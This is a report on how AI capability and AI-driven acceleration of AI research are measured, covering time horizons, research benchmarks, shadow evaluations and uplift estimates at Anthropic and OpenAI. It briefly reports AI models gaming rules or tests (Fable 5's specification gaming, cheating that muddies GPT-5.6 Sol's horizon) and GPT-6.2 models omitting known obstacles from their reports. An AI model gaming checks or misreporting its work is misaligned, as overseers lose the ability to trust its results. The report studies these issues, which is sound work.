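METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions and an automatic test of success, while most paid work has none of these advantages. In its original paper, METR rated its tasks for "messiness", using features that partly capture how difficult real-world work differs from the test tasks, and compared results on the messier and cleaner halves. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and argues that METR should have made this its main result. Those models all date from March 2025 or earlier, so the 30% figure is weak evidence about how current models perform, though they may well still do worse on messy tasks than on clean ones.

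METR accepts much of the criticism. It says that its tasks are much cleaner than economically valuable work, that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they perform substantially worse when scored holistically rather than automatically. It therefore says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do eight hours of an experienced employee's work. METR still defends the trend. It has found similar exponential growth in other fields, though at different levels, and expects horizons across all valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

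This reply holds if the gap between clean and messy work stays constant, because a constant gap, like a constant error in human times, does not change the doubling time. But if developers improve their models mainly on work that a computer can check, the horizon would grow faster on clean tasks than on everything else, and the reply would fail. Naam's comparison with companies' own figures suggests that the gap has been widening.

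In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that lead its capability index. But agents have exceeded their measured horizons on some exceptionally well-specified projects. Cotra cites agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, or moved a large game to a new platform, each of which would take a person weeks or months. In early 2026, when they did this, the best measured horizon was about 12 hours. An agent can therefore exceed its measured horizon on some projects, and may fall short of it on ordinary work.

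### Horizons for cyberattack and other fields

The UK AI Security Institute also measures cyberattack ability by task length. In May 2026 it reported that this length was doubling every few months, which suggests growth roughly similar to that on METR's suites, which are mostly software tasks. METR includes some cybersecurity tasks too, but the people it timed on them had less experience than those it timed on software. Less experienced people probably take longer, which would inflate a time horizon for cyber tasks compared with one for software.

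A company that wants to hand over its research to an AI needs reliability, so even an 80% horizon may overstate the length of task it can delegate. But an attacker who can retry needs only one success. The model in the earlier example, with its 16-hour horizon, would succeed on about 23% of attempts at 64-hour tasks, and ten independent attempts would have a 93% chance of including at least one success. Real attempts are not fully independent, but a 50% horizon can still understate what a persistent attacker could achieve.

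The method works less well where length does not predict difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's attempt to apply it to questions about videos, where the time humans took had little to do with whether models succeeded. They also cite a 2026 study that found a similarly weak relationship across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. In such fields the fitted curve is nearly flat. With a slope of 0.1 instead of 0.6, the 80% horizon would be about 15,000 times shorter than the 50% horizon, and a slight improvement in the model could make either horizon many times longer.

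## Tests of autonomous AI research

A long time horizon on software tasks does not show that a model can do research, because someone has already decided what each task is and how to tell when it is finished. A research project has roughly five parts: choosing a question, designing an experiment that could answer it, building the software, running the experiment and interpreting the results, which often sends researchers back to an earlier part. Programs can check whether code works or how fast a model trains, but none can reliably check whether a question was worth asking or whether a conclusion follows from the data. Evaluators therefore have many tests of building and running experiments, but few of choosing questions, designing experiments or interpreting results.

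### Engineering tasks with an automatic score

METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, has seven problems in research engineering, such as making a script that fine-tunes a language model run faster. For each problem, METR supplies working but mediocre code and keeps back a strong solution by an expert. The score is the share of the gap between the two that an agent closes:

share of gap closed = (s − s₀)/(s* − s₀)

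Here s is the agent's result, s₀ is the result of the starting code and s* is the result of the expert's solution. An agent that improves nothing scores 0, and one that beats the expert's solution scores more than 1.

For comparison, 61 human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. The best agents of 2024 scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours. The experts scored slightly higher than the agents with eight hours, and twice as high with a total of 32 hours spread over several attempts.

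MLE-bench, which OpenAI released the same year, uses 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. The agent trains a model for each contest, and a program ranks the model's predictions against those of the original human entrants. The benchmark score is the share of contests in which the agent would have won at least a bronze medal. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 16.9% in 2024, and Gemini 3 had reached 64.4% by February 2026, according to *AI R&D Automation*. On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce published studies from the original code and data, scores rose from 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025, according to the same summary, so the benchmark can measure little further improvement.

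PaperBench (2025) tests whether an agent can reproduce 20 machine-learning papers without the authors' code. A language model grades the work against 8,316 small requirements, which the papers' authors helped to write. This automates the grading but makes it less exact, since the model can misread the code. The best agent at launch scored 21%. On a subset of three papers, people with doctoral training in machine learning scored 41% after 48 hours of work, while OpenAI's o1 scored 27%.

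PostTrainBench tests agents on work closer to what an AI company does every day. Agents have a fixed amount of time to improve a small language model by training it further, and a program then tests the result. The best agents of early 2026 scored between 25% and 28%, compared with 51% for versions that human teams tuned.

The largest engineering tasks come from *MirrorCode*, a 25-program benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR's help. In each task, the agent must write a new program that behaves identically to an existing one. It can run the original program and read its documentation, but it can't see the code or use the internet. The agent solves the task only if its program reproduces the original's output exactly on every one of hundreds or thousands of tests. Epoch AI hides about a third of the tests, so an agent can't pass by storing the expected answers in a table. It also scores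 the finished program in a separate environment that does not contain the original.

Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes a human engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks. Even the best versions failed one of gotree's 2,001 tests, so they count as failures under the benchmark's rules. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led at launch with 56% and that every model failed on the most complex programs. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could rebuild only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

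Models have probably seen some of these open-source programs in training. Memorisation doesn't seem to explain most of the results, though, because models rebuilt several programs that had passed Epoch AI's memorisation screen and failed to rebuild others that had not passed it. A more basic limit is that the agent can settle any question about what to build by consulting the original program, while researchers have no such reference.

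### Contests to train a model faster

The NanoGPT Speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as quickly as possible. Prime Intellect, an AI company, gave agents a version that counts training steps. The starting code needs 3,290 steps and the human record is 2,600, so an agent that reached 2,876 would have closed 60% of the gap. In the company's earlier experiments, agents had struggled to come up with new ideas, perhaps because they focused too much on other people's entries. This time Prime Intellect gave them no internet access.

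Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did far better than the other models. The models differed in which experiments they chose, how carefully they carried them out and how they interpreted noisy results. A speed-up task can therefore test how well a model designs and interprets experiments, even though a program does the scoring. But no agent found a fundamentally new method, and the techniques in the winning solutions all resembled ones already in the literature.

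*Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a smaller contest, in which agents train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on a single graphics processor. People have put some effort into the speed record but have not pursued it very aggressively, so a good agent has room to improve on it. According to the paper, Fable 5 surpassed earlier models both at the task and at exploiting its rules.

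Gains on a small model may also fail to carry over to a large one. Tokenfeed's *Claude crushed an alignment benchmark then flopped in the real world* describes an experiment in which Anthropic asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to find better ways for a weak model to teach a stronger one. On a scale from 0 (no improvement) to 1 (the stronger model's full potential), human researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days. The copies reached 0.97 after five more days. All these experiments used models with at most 4 billion parameters, and when Anthropic tried the best method on its production model, the effect disappeared. A human researcher could easily make the same mistake, but interpreting a result includes asking whether it will hold elsewhere, which the automatic score did not reward.

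### What developers conclude from saturated suites

Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model had saturated most of the company's research tests, so the company turned to a staff survey in early 2026. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* recounts that the researchers surveyed said Claude could not do an entry-level researcher's job.

In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability. But on a more open-ended research task, Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue and which information to prioritise. METR concluded from all its evidence that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks.

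For its September report, METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly from earlier trends and information supplied by Anthropic, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It used its own tests only as a supplement. Later that month, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mostly because of its performance on a constrained NanoGPT Speedrun. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was not certain.

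METR had no robust measurement of its own for GPT-5.6 Sol, because its estimate of the model's time horizon ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270 depending on how it counted cheating. It still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. The conclusion was probably right, but a long-term trend is weak evidence against a sudden jump in ability.

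OpenAI's own ratings are more definite. In July it reported that no GPT-5.6 model had reached High for self-improvement. In November it concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached that level but GPT-6.2 Sol had not. Mowshowitz credits the company for admitting this "rather than dodging". Engineering tests are a reasonable indicator for that level because it concerns a model's value as an engineering assistant. For earlier system cards, OpenAI also tested models on 20 problems that had each delayed one of its major projects by at least a day. Solving them takes diagnosis as well as coding.

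OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card has no set of tests for Critical self-improvement, so its results cannot show how far Astra is from doing research better than human scientists.

### Shadow evaluations

An agent can do well in a speed contest by skilfully combining known methods. To test for new ideas, evaluators need a more open question whose answer the model has not already seen. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes such questions from unpublished research, in what it calls a shadow evaluation. An agent was given the central question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not the papers themselves. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The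 other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is facing data unlike what it was given before.

Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to run the model, GPU credits and access to the open web. It could also send drafts to AI reviewers, including a subagent that saw only the finished paper and a review form.

The researchers rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave the personas paper a 2 and the detector paper a 1. The agents had handled all the engineering, including debugging the processors they rented and running hundreds of experiments. The researchers also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

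The agents responded poorly when those ideas ran into difficulty. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The detector agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, based on small experiments. Instead of looking for a seventh in the remaining 110 hours, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this inference "a huge leap".

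More resources would probably not have helped, because both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. Their own reviewer never accepted a draft and raised many of the faults that the authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

To check whether the scaffold was the problem, the researchers gave the detector question to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex. Unlike the first agent, which had mostly failed to do so, this one tested its ideas on real-world data, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and also made no novel contribution. The researchers did not run the experiment on Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities on frontier AI research. Given Fable 5's results in the NanoGPT Speedrun, those limits evidently do not impair its performance on every research task.

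Before the experiment, the median estimate among 12 collaborators was a 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about technical trouble expected the agents to get stuck on errors, but this did not happen.

Two rejections are weak statistical evidence, ruling out only success rates above 78% at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/2) ≈ 0.78). The agents' logs are better evidence because similar failures appeared with both questions, both models and both scaffolds. But interpreting the logs takes judgment too, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for thinking that runaway self-improvement is unlikely soon.

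### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

The two papers set the questions in advance, so the agents never had to decide what was worth studying. METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, comes closer to testing this judgment. In one task, models design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers score the designs. The models have to decide what is worth measuring and how to measure it.

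Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. But recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Presumably a design can clear the bar without being one that METR would want to use. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is relevant to AI research because researchers often disagree about what an experiment shows, and running more code does not always settle the disagreement.

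Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. A grade like "borderline above the bar" has no fixed unit, and graders' standards may rise as they get used to better work.

### Automatic scores and expert verdicts

| Test | Parts of research it reaches | Scored by | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Engineering, running experiments | A program | Experts given the same hours |
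| MLE-bench | Engineering, running experiments | A program | Past contestants |
| PaperBench | Engineering, running experiments | A language model | People with doctoral training, on three papers |
| MirrorCode | Engineering | A program | Estimated working time |
| NanoGPT Speedrun | All but choosing the question, within a narrow problem | A program | The human record |
| Shadow evaluations | All but choosing the question | The original authors | The standard of a leading conference |
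| METR's evaluation design | Choosing what to study, design | METR's researchers | METR's own standard |

Automatic scoring lets evaluators repeat a test many times with little staff time. Epoch AI runs each model 90 times (three attempts at each of 30 tasks) for its public MirrorCode ranking, and no expert has to read the code. But automatic scoring also makes it easy to train models on similar tasks, which is one reason such tests saturate quickly.

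Evaluators can replace short tasks with longer ones, but comparing AI systems with humans then becomes expensive. For a benchmark of 50 tasks that take 40 hours each, paying two experts $100 an hour each to attempt every task would cost $400,000. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, many academics were shocked in 2024 that GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, cost $100,000.

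Experts can grade parts of research that programs can't score, but the process is slow. Each shadow evaluation took days of an expert's time, so Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers. Anonymous peer review takes less work for the evaluator because the conference supplies the reviewers. In 2025, an AI system called AI Scientist-v2 submitted three manuscripts to a conference workshop, and reviewers scored one above the threshold for acceptance.

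Peer review is also noisy. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees judge the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A second round of reviewing would have rejected about half the papers the first accepted. A developer can take advantage of this by submitting many papers and reporting only the successes. If each paper has a 5% chance of acceptance, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 submissions is accepted (1 − 0.95^20).

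A reliable AI reviewer could judge open-ended work cheaply. In the shadow evaluations, the AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults as the authors but listed the decisive ones among numerous minor complaints. Both papers deserved rejection, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewers recognise good research or reject everything. If they can recognise good research, developers could use their verdicts to train models, and the models' research judgment might start to improve as quickly as their coding has.

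### Whether weak judgment would hold progress back

Suppose agents remain good at engineering and poor at choosing directions and interpreting results. People would have to keep doing that part. If it takes up a share j of the work, and AI makes the rest k times faster, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1/(j + (1 − j)/k)

If j, the share of the work that AI can't speed up, is 20%, AI has to make the rest about 2.7 times faster to double the overall pace, and the overall speed-up can't exceed fivefold. If j is 60%, the limit is about 1.7, so the pace can't double. The possible speed-up therefore depends heavily on j, and nobody seems to know its value. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development is open-ended research rather than the steady improvement of well-specified measures.

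Anthropic said in June that people made only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. This suggests a small j only if the decisions are similarly important, and they may not be, because one decision about what to study can determine the purpose of hundreds of smaller ones.

When people supply the research judgment, better models clearly help on at least one kind of task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants were randomly assigned either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to help them make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. But the task had one clear measure of success, so it needed less judgment than most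 research.

OpenAI's example of GPT-5.6 Sol training the smaller Luna model is closer to real development. The prompt was fairly underspecified, and OpenAI said the model's help saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page system card does not mention it. METR (2026) warns that AI's contributions to research are hard to compare with human effort, and that companies are more likely to report successes than failures.

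The best evidence that AI with weak judgment can still greatly accelerate research comes from Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, METR attributed most of the company's roughly twofold acceleration to AI and saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The best public models were still doing poorly on tests of judgment at the time. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remain very uncertain about it.

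Poor judgment may also slow research more than the formula suggests. The formula counts only working time, but research also uses computing power. An agent that runs experiments too small to settle anything, or keeps working on a dead end, takes processors away from better experiments. If computing power is the main constraint, faster engineering can't make up for this. The formula also assumes that j stays fixed, but unreliable reports from agents would force people to spend more time checking. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI found both GPT-6.2 models more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from reports on their work. And if agents mainly recombine known methods, they may speed up progress for a while and then run short of ideas to combine.

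These arguments apply differently to Anthropic's two routes to its threshold. A model that can't tell when to abandon a failing project is unlikely to replace a research staff, so poor judgment is good evidence against full replacement. It is much weaker evidence against doubling the pace of research, because people can keep choosing the research directions while agents do most of the other work.

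## Measuring how much AI speeds up research inside the companies

A test of a model on its own can't show how much faster people do research when they work with it. In one of Anthropic's recurring tests, each new model tries to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview could make it about 52 times as fast, according to Tom's Hardware. That month, Anthropic wrote that AI was still "well short of" doubling the overall pace of the company's progress.

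By August the company still thought that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research, but it was less confident than before because its most concrete tests were saturating, Benzinga (2026) reports. Evaluators have therefore begun to study the work itself by looking at who writes the code, what researchers hand over to agents, how often the agents succeed, and how quickly the company's finished models improve.

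### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Companies and journalists quote four numbers about AI's role in the companies' research, often as if they were interchangeable. A hypothetical company shows how far they can differ. Its researchers used to spend half their time coding, but AI now writes all the code instantly, while people do everything else as before.

| Quantity | What it measures | Invented company |
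|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | Who wrote the code that enters the company's software | 100% |
| Uplift | How much more people get done with AI | Twofold at most |
| Share of research led by AI | How much of the work AI directs, with people supervising | 0% |
| Acceleration factor | How much faster models improve than in an earlier period | About 1.2 |

Output can at most double, because the other half of the work takes as long as it ever did. The acceleration factor is lower still because labour is only one input to progress. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power each year. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt models the pace of algorithmic progress as proportional to

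labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Doubling the labour then speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of 2^0.55 ≈ 1.46. If training compute contributes as much as better algorithms and keeps growing at its old rate, overall progress speeds up by a factor of (1 + 1.46)/2 ≈ 1.23.

Greenblatt also defines uplift strictly, as what he calls serial labor acceleration. A fourfold uplift means that AI helps the company as much as if all its technical staff worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. A fourfold speedup in coding alone gives a much smaller uplift.

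### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. The company warns that this figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In a July note from METR (2026), the researcher Thomas Kwa tries to estimate the true gain. The conclusions are Kwa's own, and some colleagues disagree with them.

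Kwa divides research into coding and everything else, and assumes that people split their time between the two in whatever way gets the most done. In the simplest version of the model, the uplift is M^β, where M is the factor by which code output grows and β is the share of time people spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

This is more than the invented company's limit of two, although coding took half the time in both cases. That limit applies when every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions, whereas Kwa's model lets extra code partly replace other work. For example, a researcher who can set up ten experiments in an afternoon can spend less time choosing which to run.

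Nobody knows how well code replaces other work, so Kwa uses a more general formula in which this can vary:

U = [βg^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here U is the uplift, g is how much faster an hour of coding goes, and σ measures how easily code substitutes for everything else. With code output fixed at eight times its old level and β at 0.5, the formula gives these results:

| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Time now spent coding | Uplift |
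|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (poor substitute) | 23-fold | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 (the simple version) | 8-fold | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 (good substitute) | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.9 |

The uplift hardly changes with how well code substitutes for other work. If code is a poor substitute, people shift their time away from coding, so they could have produced eight times as much code only if coding had become extremely fast, which would free a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, people spend most of their day coding, so a smaller speed-up per hour is enough to explain the output.

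The calculation is much more sensitive to whether a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In a 2025 METR trial, open-source developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold figure by the middle estimate of 1.83 gives 4.4, which implies an uplift of 2.1. People also use AI to write code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush considers it possible that AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and that half of it has little value, in which case the uplift falls to about 1.6.

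Kwa gives a central estimate of around 2.5 and thinks the true figure is probably above two. Under Greenblatt's formula, even an uplift of 2.8 would make algorithmic progress only 1.8 times as fast, so Kwa and Anthropic could both have been right that spring.

Code output has since grown much further. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports, citing a securities filing, that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times its 2024 level. Kwa's simple formula would convert that to an uplift of almost seven. Some of the increase may be real, but output would also jump if code had become so easy to produce that engineers stopped caring how much they produced.

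### What the companies record

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026 and more than 90% in September. This share has little room left to rise, so, like a saturated benchmark, it can no longer show much change.

In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February, so the measure can still rise a long way. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may judge "leading" more generously than a person would. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027. That date is uncertain because many growth curves fit two data points. A straight line from 1% to 26% reaches 50% in February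 2027, whereas a logistic curve through the same points reaches it in October 2026.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from September, reports that agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, people worked more hours in total than agents. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that some were spending up to $23,000 a day by November.

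These figures measure input, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday to the total. OpenAI also found that its researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, but it notes that its computing power grew a lot over the same period.

OpenAI sorted the agents' text into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Use grew in every phase between January and August. Writing research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January. Technical help and monitoring of training runs grew noticeably. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the text, but deciding which project to drop takes little text, so this method would understate planning even if agents did a lot of it.

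Some of the more convincing evidence comes from data on how often researchers ask colleagues for help, which don't depend on anyone estimating their own productivity. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours to help colleagues with failing experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team ended its sessions. Posts to one of the main internal support channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions.

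OpenAI also measures how often agents succeed at delegated tasks. It uses an AI classifier to estimate from the task records how long each task would have taken a person, and to judge whether the agent completed it. The company excludes tasks whose outcome is unclear. In the six months before the September post, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

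OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, up from 23% in March. Results varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

Google has begun to publish similar data in its card for Gemini 4 Argon. Ratios Naam calculates from the card imply that agents at Google succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes, compared with about 12 minutes for OpenAI.

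### Trials and surveys of uplift

A randomised trial can show what researchers would have achieved without AI, which usage data can't. METR ran one in early 2025, using tasks that open-source developers had already planned to do and deciding at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, so they overestimated their own speed by a factor of about 1.4 (1.2 × 1.19).

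The slowdown finding is out of date. METR wrote in February 2026 that AI probably now sped developers up more than it had a year earlier, but that its follow-up trial was very weak evidence of how much. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who took part. Developers who relied heavily on AI also had a good reason to avoid a study that made them work without it. Some developers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long they had spent on each task.

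METR's November pilot avoids much of this problem. Every participant has an AI model and does the same task, and METR counts only hours of active human work, however many agents are running. People with Claude Fable 5 worked about 1.8 times as fast as people with the older Opus 4.6. This design can't measure uplift over working without AI, since no participant does so, but it can be repeated for each new model, and a series of such comparisons would show whether the gains are growing.

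Companies more often ask their staff. In late 2025, heavy users at Anthropic reported a median twofold uplift, according to a forum post by wunan. With Mythos Preview the reported figure was fourfold, though Greenblatt thought an uplift that large, in the strict sense, was very unlikely. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by October 2026, staff voting with emoji in informal polls put the uplift at about twelvefold on average.

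The 2025 trial gives reason to doubt such answers, but correcting for its 1.4-fold overestimate would only reduce 12 to about eight. Nobody knows whether the error is still that size, and the developers in the trial had less experience with AI than Anthropic's staff do. A larger problem may be that people answer with tasks in mind that they would not have done without AI. If a researcher uses AI to make a chart in ten minutes that would have taken a day by hand, the speed-up is almost fiftyfold. But without AI the researcher would have skipped the chart, and it may be worth no more than ten minutes of work.

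In a survey published in May, METR (2026) tried to separate speed, meaning the difference in how long tasks take, from value, meaning what respondents, their teams or their leaders would find valuable. The same month, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of its own 16-person survey in a risk report. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and concluded that the answers provided little evidence about the level of risk.

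### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR then tried to measure the acceleration at Anthropic directly. Its staff worked on this from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with effort equal to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

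The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could first use it, so that the timeline could include models the company never released. METR then compared growth in the index since October 2025 with growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Analysis | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
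| Other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

A factor of 1.9 means that Anthropic made almost two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score. METR also varied its assumption about how difficulty is distributed across tasks, which gave the range from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa writes that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the scale of the capability index, which is partly a matter of choice.

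The unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more plausible. Mowshowitz thinks they rule out another possible explanation of the public models, that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise kept to its old pace. Including them also raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9.

The result for all developers is harder to interpret. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. A slow stretch before late 2025 could also exaggerate the later growth. If Anthropic was partly catching up with competitors, some of its doubling would end once it caught up.

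METR based its overall judgment on the index and other evidence, some of which Anthropic did not let it publish, and not everyone on its team agreed with that judgment. It applies to tasks that people can specify clearly and grade. AI could speed up progress on those tasks without speeding up open-ended work.

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025 and that AI became the main cause later. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. Anthropic's staff had no consensus, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was contributing. For now AI mostly helps people, and METR found that AI could not yet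 make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life".

If Anthropic's pace of progress had exactly doubled and AI had contributed 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace without AI (2 − 0.8). AI would therefore be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2/1.2), a little short of the twofold difference that Anthropic's threshold also requires.

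### Whether more computing power explains it

Models improve when companies train them with more computing power, even if researchers have no new ideas. Outsiders had suspected this explanation since the spring. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considers whether Mythos Preview was simply a larger kind of model, as leaked information suggested, in which case its jump might be temporary. But it found no reliable estimates of the computing power used to train recent models.

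METR, which had Anthropic's figures, says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Growth in training compute can explain an acceleration only if that growth has itself sped up. If training compute triples every year, it adds the same amount to progress each year.

The extra progress must then have come from better algorithms and data, which must have improved at more than twice their old rate. In Anthropic's illustration of its threshold, a year at double the pace brings an 81-fold gain instead of a ninefold one. If computing power still only triples, better algorithms must account for the remaining 27-fold gain, compared with threefold in a normal year. A 27-fold gain equals three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3), so algorithms would be improving three times as fast as before.

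Cotra estimates from similar reasoning that algorithmic progress at Anthropic is going two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, that speedup requires the square of the increase in labour, or four to nine times as much. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that the uplift today may be around tenfold, close to the twelvefold figure from the staff polls.

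That estimate depends on how much computing power researchers had for experiments, not counting what was used to train the final models. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that METR ruled out only the computing power for final training as a cause. If AI lets researchers set up three times as many experiments, a sensible company will also give them three times the computing power to run them. Under Greenblatt's formula, algorithmic progress then triples with an uplift of only 3. If the computing power for experiments had stayed on its old path, tripling progress would need an uplift of 3^(1/0.55) ≈ 7.4.

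On Tadepalli's account, AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80% to 44% (0.55 × 80%), and computing power for experiments accounts for another 36%. The uplift this account requires is much closer to Kwa's 2.5-fold estimate than to the twelvefold figure from the polls.

The argument assumes that Anthropic could get more computing power without paying ever more for it. That is doubtful because processors are scarce and the company also needs them for training and for customers. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), Tadepalli calculates that AI would keep its 80% share only if the cost of additional computing power rose about 2.5 times with every doubling. Outsiders can't tell how accurate this is without Anthropic's figures on experiments.

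Part of the disagreement is about which gains to attribute to AI. If Anthropic bought more processors for experiments because AI had made experiments easier to set up, one could also credit AI with the results of the added experiments. But the distinction between gains from AI and gains from computing power matters to anyone who wants to slow the acceleration. If Tadepalli is right, limiting the computing power available for research would slow progress even while agents kept getting better.

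### Why agents do worse at work than on benchmarks

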